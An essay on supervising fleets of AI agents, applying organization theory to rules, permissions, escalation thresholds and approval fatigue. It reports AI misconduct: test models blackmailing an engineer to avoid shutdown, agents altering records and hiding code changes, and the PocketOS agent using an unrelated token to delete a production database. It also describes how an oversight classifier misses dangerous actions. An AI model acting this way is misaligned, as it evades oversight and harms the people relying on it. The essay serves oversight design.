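Nobody could write rules that would make someone a good boutique buyer, but the owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margin, unsold stock and markdowns. Ouchi recommended using several such measures together. An agent could make a program faster by leaving out part of the calculation, so a supervisor who measures speed should also check that the program's answers are still correct.

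The research task is hard to supervise because a discovery's value may not be clear for decades and no list of steps leads to one. Ouchi argued that laboratories rely on what he called "clan" control, in which they choose people whose long education has taught them to value good science and keep up rituals, such as seminars and journal articles, that reward the right attitudes. An agent can write fifty plausible research proposals in an afternoon, but the supervisor has no test for picking out the good ones. Someone who knows the field has to read them, which keeps the number of agents small.

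A task can move to an easier cell if someone works out a reliable method or writes a good test. Control also has to change during a long project. *Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination*, an analysis of product development at nine circuit-board operations and four makers of aircraft tubing, found that departments typically change how they coordinate over the life of a project. An agent building a new billing system may need direct supervision while the design is unsettled, but only tests once it is filling in the details.

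Output checks also work best when each agent has its own result to produce. Mintzberg retold a story from the Waterloo campaign in which Napoleon and Marshal Ney each prepared an excellent plan of attack. Both plans relied on the same corps for the final blow, and it spent the day marching back and forth between the two battlefields without fighting. Someone checking each plan separately would have approved both, and separate checks can likewise miss conflicts between agents that share a budget.

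### Do wide spans require rules?

Mintzberg proposed that the more an organization standardizes its work, the more people one manager can supervise. The best-known evidence comes from Joan Woodward's study of manufacturers in South Essex, England, in the 1950s.

Mintzberg reproduced Woodward's figures for 78 firms. In mass production, where workers repeat standard tasks, a first-line supervisor had almost 50 workers on average, and a few had more than 80. The average was under 25 in firms that made single items or small batches, and under 15 in firms that ran continuous processes, such as chemical plants. The widest spans were in the firms with the most standardized work, as Mintzberg's proposal predicts.

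Middle managers in mass production, however, had rather narrow spans, which Mintzberg attributed to the time they spent with the specialists who designed the standards. The wide span on the factory floor therefore depended on a good deal of work elsewhere. One person who runs 40 agents alone has to do that work too, and writing and correcting procedures leaves less time for reviews.

Process firms also show that automation doesn't always widen spans of control. They had the narrowest spans at the first level because their workers formed small groups that sorted out problems among themselves, so a small group doesn't always mean close supervision.

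A wide span does not always depend on written rules. Mintzberg and fifty colleagues worked under a single dean with no department heads, and their long professional training took the place of close supervision. He also cited Ivancevich and Donnelly's comparison of three sales organizations. The flattest had about 14 salespeople per manager, against 11 and 10 in the others. Its salespeople planned their own visits, set their own monthly quotas and felt less emphasis on rules. They also reported less stress and performed more efficiently. Sales are easy to count, which probably made this freedom less risky.

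Wide spans can still reduce the quality of decisions. In a laboratory experiment by Carzo and Yanouzas, which Mintzberg also described, groups of 15 people estimated demand for a product and ordered stock. Some groups had one president over 14 people, while others had four levels with two subordinates per manager. Both kinds of group took about the same time, but the groups with more levels earned higher profits. The researchers thought this was because more people had analysed each decision before it became final.

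A wide span of control therefore requires some substitute for direct supervision, but not necessarily formalization. Written rules are the usual substitute when the work is routine and the workers have little training.

Uncertainty limits how much people can rely on rules. Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974), in *A Task Contingent Model Of Work-Unit Structure*, proposed that a work unit's structure depends on how difficult its tasks are and how much they vary, and distinguished "systematized", "service" and "group" modes. Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig (1976), in *Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations*, studied 197 work units in a large employment agency and found that larger units relied more on impersonal rules and plans. Where tasks were more uncertain, people relied less on rules and more on talking to each other and meetings.

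Size and uncertainty therefore pull in opposite directions. Forty agents are too many to supervise without rules, but if their cases are all unusual, the rules won't settle many of them. The invented office shows how much this matters. Suppose the supervisor reviews only the cases that no rule settles. The number of agents one person can handle is then

review time / (cases per agent × share that no rule settles × time per review).

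With 360 minutes a day, 30 cases per agent and 4 minutes per review, the results are as follows.

| Share of cases that rules settle | Cases per agent left for the supervisor | Agents one person can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 3 |
| 70% | 9 | 10 |
| 90% | 3 | 30 |
| 98% | 0.6 | 150 |

Ouchi suggested that an organization can write a fairly small set of rules for 90% of events and let someone in authority decide the other 10%. With 40 agents, that 10% would be 120 cases, or eight hours of reviews for a supervisor who has six hours to do them. If the same agents investigated suspected fraud and rules settled only 70% of cases, the supervisor could handle only ten agents. Once rules settle most cases, settling a few percent more greatly widens the span. Going from 90% to 98% raises the number of agents from 30 to 150. A supervisor who wants a wider span may therefore gain more from writing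 a rule for the most common unusual case than from reading faster.

These are best cases because they assume that the rules are right, agents recognize when no rule applies, and the supervisor spends no time auditing the rest.

The employment agency's staff could also ask colleagues with different experience when a case was uncertain. Agents can confer too, but copies of one model tend to share their errors. If the uncertain cases must go to a person, one supervisor receives them all.

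### Matching a team's structure to its task

Contingency theory in organizational research holds that the best structure depends on the work, and this also seems true of how agents work with each other. In an experiment called ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. Which structure performed better depended on the task, and the better one raised performance by up to 13 percentage points.

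Agents that work together tend to settle early on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an "idea basin". In their mathematics experiments, a phased organization made agents explore alternatives and then had a team check each promising answer. With this structure, the solve rate rose from 35% to 78%, or about ten more problems out of 23.

That is a large gain on a small set of problems, and 13 points is the most that a better structure added, not the typical gain. The experiments did not measure whether a person would notice a bad result or how long a review would take. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a proof is either valid or not. In Ouchi's terms, nobody knows the steps in advance, but someone can check the result.

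A structure that improves the agents' work could make the supervisor's job easier or harder. If a team of agents rejects most of the wrong answers, fewer wrong answers reach the supervisor. But by Graicunas's count, ten agents in one group have 90 cross relationships, while two separate teams of five have 40 in total. If the single group does better work, the supervisor may have to accept knowing less about how it reached its answer.

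### Training in place of rules

Training, the last of Mintzberg's mechanisms, is the most attractive for somebody with many agents. Hospitals rely on it instead of writing a rule for every patient, and Mintzberg cited a five-hour open-heart operation in which the surgeons and anaesthetists hardly spoke to each other. *Structure in 5's*, a shorter account of the same theory, describes a "Professional Bureaucracy" that combines extensive training with little formalization and large working units. If a model had equally good training, a supervisor might run many agents with few rules.

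There is a good case for training the agents, because it can help with situations that no rule anticipated, which take up most of the supervisor's time. Training also costs no more for a hundred agents than for one. Ouchi thought clan control impractical for most modern organizations because it doesn't work with high turnover or very different kinds of people, but copies of one model all start with the same training and don't leave. Switching to a new model, however, is like replacing the whole staff at once.

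Ouchi noted that doctors and nurses learn values as well as skills, and that their certificates are evidence of both. The equivalent for a model is alignment training, which aims to make it behave as its developers intend, including in situations they didn't foresee. In earlier tests, some models placed in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this behavior and carry over to other situations.

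Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in dilemmas similar to those in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

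The researchers then tried training the model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Only 3 million tokens of these conversations were needed to match the result from 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19%.

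In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefits lasted through later training. The models learned more from reasons than from examples of the right action, which suggests that principles might replace some rules.

But a blackmail rate of 19% would be unacceptable in a human professional, and these tests measure only serious misconduct. An agent that would never blackmail anyone may still misread a receipt or skip a dull check. Kutasov and colleagues also wrote that their methods would not stop a model from learning to "reward hack", or get a high score by a shortcut, if its other training encouraged that.

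A follow-up study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog found problems outside the original tests. In simulated workplaces, agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was standing in for someone else. Several of these actions would corrupt the records a supervisor uses to check the work.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was more pessimistic about training in general. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to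 tell from their text why they acted.

The two accounts are compatible. Lindsey described what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and found a few that worked well beyond the cases they covered. Their first attempt, which used examples close to the test, generalized poorly in the way Lindsey described. A model whose training generalized well and one whose training did not may behave identically on ordinary cases, which makes it hard for a supervisor to tell them apart.

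Trained people are also easier to rely on in some ways. A hospital can check a doctor's licence and past work, and if one doctor has poor judgment, the others probably don't share the same fault, whereas a gap in a model's training affects every copy. Mintzberg repeated the observation that kings trusted the governors of distant colonies because the kings had trained them personally. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, a 2025 comparison of companies with systems of agents, notes that management sets a company's goals, while the user or the provider sets an agent's. A supervisor of agents usually has to trust training that somebody else designed for many customers.

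Even very good training leaves many mistakes at this volume. If the agents in the invented office got 99% of cases right, 12 a day would still be wrong, and checking 90 cases at random would catch about one of them.

The supervisor could rely on training for the parts of a refund case that are hard to write down, such as how to answer an upset customer or whether a story is believable. A permission could stop any agent from paying more than $200 without approval, and an automatic test could compare each payment with the original order. The supervisor would then spend the six hours on large refunds, failed tests and a sample of the rest.

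## Writing rules and permissions for agents

Somebody has to write that $200 limit and decide what else the refund agents may do. It helps to start from what the agents are able to do, which is usually more than anyone intended.

### Listing and sorting the actions

The supervisor first lists every action that the agents' tools and accounts make possible, including those that no refund case requires. An agent that looks up orders may also be able to cancel them, because the same login permits both. For each action, the supervisor considers how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it, then allows the action, forbids it or requires approval.

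| Action | Harm from one mistake | Can someone undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Very low | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Send a reply to a customer | Moderate | No, but a correction can follow | Allow |
| Refund up to $200 | Low | Seldom | Allow, up to a daily total |
| Refund more than $200 | High | Seldom | Require approval |
| Change a customer's bank details | High | Not once money has gone out | Require approval |
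| Delete a customer's record | High | Only from a backup | Forbid |
| Edit the rulebook | High, since every agent reads it | Yes, but the error spreads first | Forbid |

One mistaken refund of $200 does little harm, but the same mistake in all 1,200 cases would cost $240,000 in a day, so there should be a limit on the day's total as well as on each payment. Approval takes the supervisor's time, so it suits only actions that could do harm and are fairly rare. Any action missing from the list should also require approval, because a list of forbidden actions covers only what its writer thought of.

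The supervisor then writes stop conditions, which tell an agent when to stop and report even if its next action would be allowed. Good stop conditions refer to something the agent or a program can observe, such as a failed login, a step that has failed three times, or a mismatch between the customer's message and the order about what the customer bought. A condition like "Stop if something seems wrong" leaves the agent to decide what counts as wrong. The condition should also explain how to stop. For example, an agent that has cancelled an order but not yet refunded it should issue the refund or reverse the cancellation before stopping.

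### Instructions and enforced permissions

The supervisor can give the agents an instruction never to refund more than $200 without approval, and they will probably comply. Alternatively, the supervisor can use an enforced permission, where the payment system rejects any larger refund that lacks an approval, whatever an agent tries.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a model follows a constraint in its prompt only with some probability. A capable model follows a three-step recipe most of the time, but with twenty or more rules it may forget some of them by the fifth step. Even a very reliable agent would break some instructions at the office's volume. If the refund limit mattered in all 1,200 daily cases and agents followed it in 99.9% of them, they would break it about once a day.

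Permissions can only enforce limits that a program can check, such as an amount, a recipient or a folder. A payment system can't check whether a refund is fair. The supervisor therefore needs instructions for matters that require understanding, and permissions for every action in the table that agents must not take alone.

At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, an agent had access to far more than its task required. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a problem with its login details, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or storage unit, at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

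The agent looked for a token, a digital key that lets software use a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single command through Railway's API, the interface that programs use, and in nine seconds deleted the live database and the backups on the same volume. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) dates the deletion to April 24 and reports that Crane was watching from his computer.

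Farrant (2026) noted in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* that no human had approved the deletion. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. At first he had only a three-month-old backup, but Crane and Railway both said the data was later restored, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

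One of the agent's written rules prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule didn't cover this case, because the agent used Railway's API, not git. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had violated every principle it was given. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can write a plausible explanation after the fact. Whether or not the agent broke the rule, the rule did not prevent the deletion. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

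Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project and environment. He conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. A token that worked only in staging would probably have prevented the loss. However, Abdelwahab did not describe a token that could only change domains, so part of Crane's complaint stands.

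A supervisor who listed only the actions needed for the task would have missed this danger, because nobody expected the agent to use that token. The list has to include every login and token the agent can reach, even those in forgotten files, so that the supervisor can remove whatever the task doesn't need.

Railway's main fix was to make deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions in its dashboard already were (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). This protects customers only if somebody notices the deletion in time, but it works even when an agent ignores every instruction.

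### Rules and standards

A supervisor writing instructions for agents has to choose how much to decide in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a ban on excessive speed, courts decide much of the content afterwards, when they judge whether a particular driver went too fast.

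A rule costs more to write because someone has to work out the answers beforehand. A standard costs more to apply because someone has to work out the answer in each case. Rules therefore pay where cases are frequent and alike. The number of cases at which a rule has repaid the extra work is

(time to write the rule − time to write the standard) / (time to apply the standard − time to apply the rule).

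Suppose the refund office gets complaints about late parcels. The supervisor can write a standard, "offer fair compensation", in 10 minutes, or spend 180 minutes studying old cases and writing a rule, in the form of a table of compensation by days late. Deciding a case takes 4 minutes under the standard and half a minute with the table. The table therefore takes 170 minutes longer to write but saves 3.5 minutes per case, so it makes up the extra time after about 49 cases. An office with 40 late parcels a day reaches that number on the second day, while one with two a month takes more than two years.

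A rule also gives wrong answers in cases its writer did not foresee. Suppose the table's error rate is 5 percentage points higher than the standard's, and each error takes 20 minutes to correct. This adds an average of one minute per case and raises the break-even point to 68 cases. If the difference were 17.5 percentage points, corrections would take up all the time saved and the rule would never break even.

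Kaplow was writing about human judges and officials. An agent can apply "fair compensation" to thousands of cases without taking any of the supervisor's time, which removes most of the rule's advantage. The rule still saves the supervisor time when checking, because consulting a table is quicker than reconsidering what is fair. If the supervisor checks 7.5% of cases, the saving is 3.5 minutes × 7.5%, or about 0.26 minutes per case, and the rule breaks even after 648 cases instead of 49. About 1.3% more errors under the rule would then be enough to cancel the saving.

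This favours standards if agents apply them about as well as the supervisor would. If agents make more mistakes with the standard than with the table, the rule may be worth writing almost immediately. The choice therefore depends more on how consistently a model applies a standard than on how much work applying it takes.

Several tests found that models answer legal questions inconsistently. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested leading models on 500 difficult legal questions. The models sometimes changed their answer about which side should win, even with identical wording and settings meant to remove randomness. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' judgments about the ordinary meaning of legal language changed when the researchers reworded the question, although most of the models in that study had little training beyond predicting text.

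*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) asked five models whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 principles adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For two, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

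The legal questions in these tests were deliberately hard, a single dissenting model counted as disagreement, and the models are now old. An office that uses one model for ordinary refunds would probably see less variation. But He and colleagues also found that models differ in how broadly they interpret a principle, so changing models could shift many decisions at once without anyone editing the rulebook. A supervisor can check for this by running the same past cases through both models before switching.

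The study also tested a remedy borrowed from the courts, which use settled methods to interpret laws. Telling all five models to use the same one of twelve methods, such as reading a principle narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement, although some methods didn't help with some principles. The supervisor could say whether "fair compensation" covers inconvenience or only lost money, and attach a few decided cases as examples.

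Kaplow noted another advantage of rules, which remains even when standards are easy to apply. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. The office can publish its compensation table, and a customer can work out the refund before writing in. With a standard, even the supervisor may not know what an agent will offer until the agent makes the offer.

### How rulebooks fail

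The git rule at PocketOS left a gap because it named a tool rather than the harm, which was permanent deletion. Rules that describe the harm leave fewer gaps, but they are vaguer, so the supervisor has to rely more on the agent's interpretation.

Rules can also conflict. An agent can't follow both "Reply within an hour" and "confirm the delivery date with the carrier first" if the carrier takes a day to answer. A supervisor can settle such conflicts by ranking the rules, as legal systems rank laws, but ranking doesn't help when the conflict is within one rule. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which have a strict order. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. When told that a deadly virus was spreading outside, the model locked a couple in the elevator to protect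 them. It later released them on the grounds that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

Another failure is following a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. In 1940, the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials can come to treat following the rules as an end in itself, which he called the displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot on Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition. US officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, even though it was an American expedition.

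Merton argued that officials follow a rule's wording and miss its point because their training and careers reward caution and conformity. An agent has no career, but it can make the same mistake. If the refund rules require a photograph of the damage, an agent might ask a customer for a photograph of a parcel that never arrived.

There is some evidence that models can avoid this mistake. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that a rule's text and purpose both affected models' judgments of whether someone had violated it, much as they do for people. But *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment in which sympathy had influenced professional judges. Precedent strongly affected the model but sympathy did not, and no change to the prompt made it decide more like the judges. For refunds, ignoring sympathy may be an advantage, since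 customers would not get larger payments for moving stories. The supervisor should state whether hardship matters, because a model may not assume that it does.

After each failure, the supervisor is tempted to add another rule, and eventually the rulebook becomes too long. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Eliav asked five models to write short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as avoiding exclamation marks or including a certain word. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that by 80 rules, practically no essay followed all of them, regardless of how Eliav formatted the list or where it appeared.

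The models may still have followed most of the rules. If a model followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of essays. The test is also harder than following an office rulebook because every rule applied to every essay, whereas a refund case might involve only five. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) tested reasoning from sets of rules. Several models did reasonably well with 100 rules but much worse with 500 or 1,000, especially when they had to combine several rules.

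Models follow instructions less accurately as a conversation gets longer. *Instruction Capacity* cites tests in which models' accuracy fell between the first and last turns by more than 11% with one constraint to follow and by more than 38% with several. An agent that has worked for hours may need to reread its most important rules.

Long rulebooks are hard for the supervisor too. Eighty rules make 3,160 pairs, any of which might conflict, and nobody will check them all by hand. One solution is to show an agent only the rules for its current step. *Dynamic System Instructions and Tool Exposure for Efficient Agentic LLMs* (2026) describes a system that does this but always shows the safety rules, in case its search for relevant rules misses something important. Enforced permissions also shorten the rulebook, since an agent needs only a brief explanation of a limit it cannot exceed.

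### Rules that help the work and rules that only police it

Some studies of employees linked formalization to stress, absence and dissatisfaction, while others found that it made responsibilities clearer and reduced alienation. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) argued that researchers had measured the amount of formalization and neglected its type. Enabling formalization helps people do their work and deal with surprises, whereas coercive formalization is meant to force compliance from people whom management doesn't trust.

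At one company with a certified quality system, engineers wrote procedures without giving reasons, and workers had to sign them like contracts. The workers secretly used inefficient workarounds. At NUMMI, a California car plant that used Toyota's methods, workers timed their own tasks and wrote detailed procedures with their supervisors. If a worker departed from a procedure, the plant concluded that either the worker needed training or the procedure needed revision. Both workplaces were highly formalized, but only NUMMI used departures from its procedures to find flaws in them.

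Adler and Borys drew four features of enabling procedures from research on designing usable machines. Each feature suggests a test for an agent's rulebook.

| Feature | Test for the rulebook |
|---|---|
| Repair: users can fix problems themselves | Can an agent report that a rule does not fit the case, and does someone read the report? |
| Internal transparency: users can see how the procedure works | Does each rule give its reason, and can the supervisor see which rule an agent applied and on what facts? |
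| Global transparency: users understand the wider system | Does the agent know what happens before and after its own step? |
| Flexibility: users can exercise discretion | Which rules may an agent depart from, and does it record when it does? |

The photograph rule would fail the first two tests on its own. If the rule included its reason ("so that we can claim the cost from the carrier") and the agent had a way to report a poor fit, the agent could see that a photograph makes no sense for a missing parcel and tell the supervisor. For the second test, software should log the rule and the facts when the agent makes the decision, because an explanation the supervisor requests later may be no more reliable than the confession at PocketOS.

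Adler and Borys were concerned with how employees felt about rules, while a supervisor of agents mostly wants to know whether the rules work. Some rules for agents also need to be coercive. An agent should be able to report that the $200 limit is too low, but not raise it. Adler later argued, in *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy*, that employees who find bureaucracy enabling typically experience it as coercive at the same time.

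### Revising the rulebook

The supervisor can revise the rules using complaints, failed tests, near misses and reports of rules that don't fit. A new problem doesn't always need a new rule. If an agent could do serious harm, the supervisor should change its permissions. If the problem is common, a rule may be worth the time it takes to write, but if it is rare, adding an example to an existing standard may be enough.

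Models can help draft these rules. In *AIR* (2026), a system for detecting and containing harmful actions by agents, researchers gave GPT-5 a description of each agent and its tools, asked it to write rules for different risks, and tested the rules without correcting them. Among tasks that ran successfully, the rules detected more than 80% of incidents in every setting. But some rules were too tailored to particular examples and others were too abstract to apply, so the researchers concluded that people need to check and correct such rules.

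Before adopting a rule change, the supervisor can rerun a set of old cases with known answers, including ordinary ones that the previous rules handled well. If the photograph rule now exempts missing parcels, the rerun should show that agents still ask for photographs of broken plates. It may also show that some rules made no difference to any case, and the supervisor can consider deleting those. A rule against a rare disaster will also look unnecessary, so the supervisor should find out why a rule was written before deleting it.

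## Deciding which cases reach the human

Some cases, such as a refund over the limit or a complaint that fits no rule, need a person's decision even with good rules and permissions. The supervisor has to choose in advance which cases the agents and automatic checks will escalate, and what an agent should do while it waits for an answer.

### Waiting for consent or acting unless stopped

An agent under management by consent proposes an action and waits for the supervisor to approve it, while an agent under management by exception goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it. These are levels 5 and 6 on a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out.

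The difference matters most when the supervisor is too busy to respond, because work stops and requests pile up under consent, but work continues unreviewed under exception.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested both arrangements, along with manual control, on operators who each handled up to four simulated drones. Operators performed best and understood the situation best under consent. But a follow-up study in 2004 found no difference, according to Cummings and Mitchell in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*.

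Cummings and Mitchell got a different result again from a four-drone simulation. In the version they considered closest to management by consent, the computer suggested changes to the schedule and the operator decided. Under management by exception, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each step. Under high workload, operators who received suggestions scored worst, while those who managed by exception did about as well as those with manual control. The suggestions came with a display that highlighted busy periods ahead, and operators made extra work for themselves by repeatedly asking to postpone targets. The poor scores may therefore be due more to a distracting display than to management by consent.

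Under management by exception, the computer fired whenever a drone was at its planned target, armed and within its time window. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by chat message, and the operator had to connect the message with the coming shot and prevent it. Operators who managed by exception did best on questions about the current situation, yet they hit more wrong targets than two of the other three groups. The difference was not statistically significant, as expected with three people in each group. Cummings and Mitchell suspected automation bias, a tendency not to look for evidence against what a computer recommends.

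They concluded that management by exception may be unsuitable for actions where a mistake has severe consequences, such as firing a weapon, but more suitable for reconnaissance. The refund office's permissions already divide its work this way, since changes to bank details need approval and replies to customers don't. The office could send small refunds to the bank in one batch at the end of the day, which would give the supervisor several hours to stop one.

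A veto is only useful if the supervisor has time to use it. In the earlier queue of six agents, about two thirds of new requests would wait more than 30 seconds, so most 30-second veto periods would end before the supervisor had opened the request.

### Approval fatigue

Requiring consent for every action can leave a supervisor too little time to examine what they approve, even though it seems safer. If each refund case involves five actions, such as opening the order and writing to the customer, the office's 1,200 daily cases would produce 6,000 requests. A supervisor with six hours would have 3.6 seconds for each. The records would show human approval for every action, but the supervisor would have examined almost nothing. In the same six hours, they could examine 90 whole cases properly.

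By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of the requests may deserve approval, so the high rate isn't proof of carelessness. But it explains how the habit forms, because someone who approved everything without reading it would make the same decision as these users 93% of the time and would rarely notice any harm.

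Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with many agents. In the drone simulation, one overloaded operator concentrated on two of the four drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes before noticing, and missed six. Two people are not much evidence, but a supervisor who falls behind would probably also do better to pause some agents than to keep trying to watch them all.

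Predicting the human's answers can reduce the number of requests. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model trained on people's decisions about which data an agent may use. It predicted their decisions correctly 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it was confident. An agent could therefore ask only when the prediction was uncertain, although about one in 18 of the confident predictions would still be wrong. Such a model also learns people's mistakes, so one trained on the decisions of a supervisor with approval fatigue would learn to approve requests.

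### Setting a threshold

Alternatively, an automatic check can examine every finished case and send only the suspicious ones to the supervisor. Suppose 24 of the office's 1,200 daily cases (2%) are wrong. The check catches 80% of them, or about 19, but also flags 5% of the 1,176 good cases, or about 59. The supervisor receives 78 cases, which take 312 minutes to review at 4 minutes each. About one in four of these is a real error, and the check misses about five errors a day.

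This is a much better use of time than reading cases at random, since 78 random cases would contain only one or two errors. But the supervisor still spends about 235 of the 312 minutes on cases where nothing is wrong, and that share grows as the agents improve. If only 0.5% of cases were wrong, the same check would flag about 65 a day, and only one in 13 would be a real error. Better agents can make approval fatigue worse, because the supervisor gets used to false alarms.

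If the office doubles to 80 agents, the check flags 156 cases, but the supervisor has time to review only 90. If they review 90 in no particular order, they find about 22 of the day's 48 errors. The other 26 get through, including 16 that the check had flagged.

The supervisor can do better by raising the threshold. Most checks give each case a score for how suspicious it looks and flag every case above some value. Assume that the scores of good cases and wrong cases form two bell curves of the same width, which statisticians call an equal-variance normal model. The distance between the centres of the curves measures how well the check separates the two kinds of case. For a check that flags 80% of wrong cases and 5% of good ones, the distance in standard deviations is

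z(0.80) + z(0.95) = 0.84 + 1.64 ≈ 2.49,

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. Raising the threshold doesn't change this distance, so it reduces both false alarms and correct flags. The threshold that produces exactly 90 flags catches just under 70% of the errors.

| | 40 agents | 80 agents, same threshold | 80 agents, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
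| Wrong cases | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong cases flagged | 19 | 38 | 33 |
| Good cases flagged | 59 | 118 | 57 |
| Total flags | 78 | 156 | 90 |
| Minutes needed (360 available) | 312 | 624 | 360 |
| Errors the supervisor never sees | 5 | 26 | 15 |

Doubling the number of agents from 40 to 80 triples the number of errors that get through, even with the higher threshold. It also uses up the 48 minutes the supervisor had left to audit a few unflagged cases at random. Setting aside ten of the 90 reviews for these audits is probably worth it, since it would let through only about one more error a day.

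A single threshold also treats all errors as equally serious. A $190 refund with a 10% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $19, while a $10 refund with a 50% chance has an expected loss of $5. An office that wants to save money should flag the $190 refund first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

Anthropic faced the same trade-off when it built "auto mode", in which a second model decides whether to allow Claude Code's actions. Some harmless actions, such as reading files, go ahead automatically. Among the rest, a fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The test included only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true miss rate after both stages could be from about 9% to 30%.

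A check that accurate would send the supervisor only about 25 of the office's cases a day. But a check on refunds would probably be less accurate, because a mistaken refund looks much like a correct one, while deleting a shared database looks different from ordinary work.

When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, and it alerts the user only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try again without interrupting the user. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review where the stakes are high. In most of the misses it examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action.

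### How experienced users supervise agents

People who use coding agents a lot tend to move from consent, where they approve each action, towards exception, where the agent acts unless they step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user, typically after about 45 seconds.

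Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a news site, reported the same figures under a heading saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are defensible because the interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91% of turns still ran without an interruption.

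The data can't establish that experienced users monitor well. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so part of the change may come from people discovering a setting they prefer. Those who reached 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up earlier.

Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Above all, the study counted interruptions, not errors, so it doesn't show how many uninterrupted turns needed an interruption.

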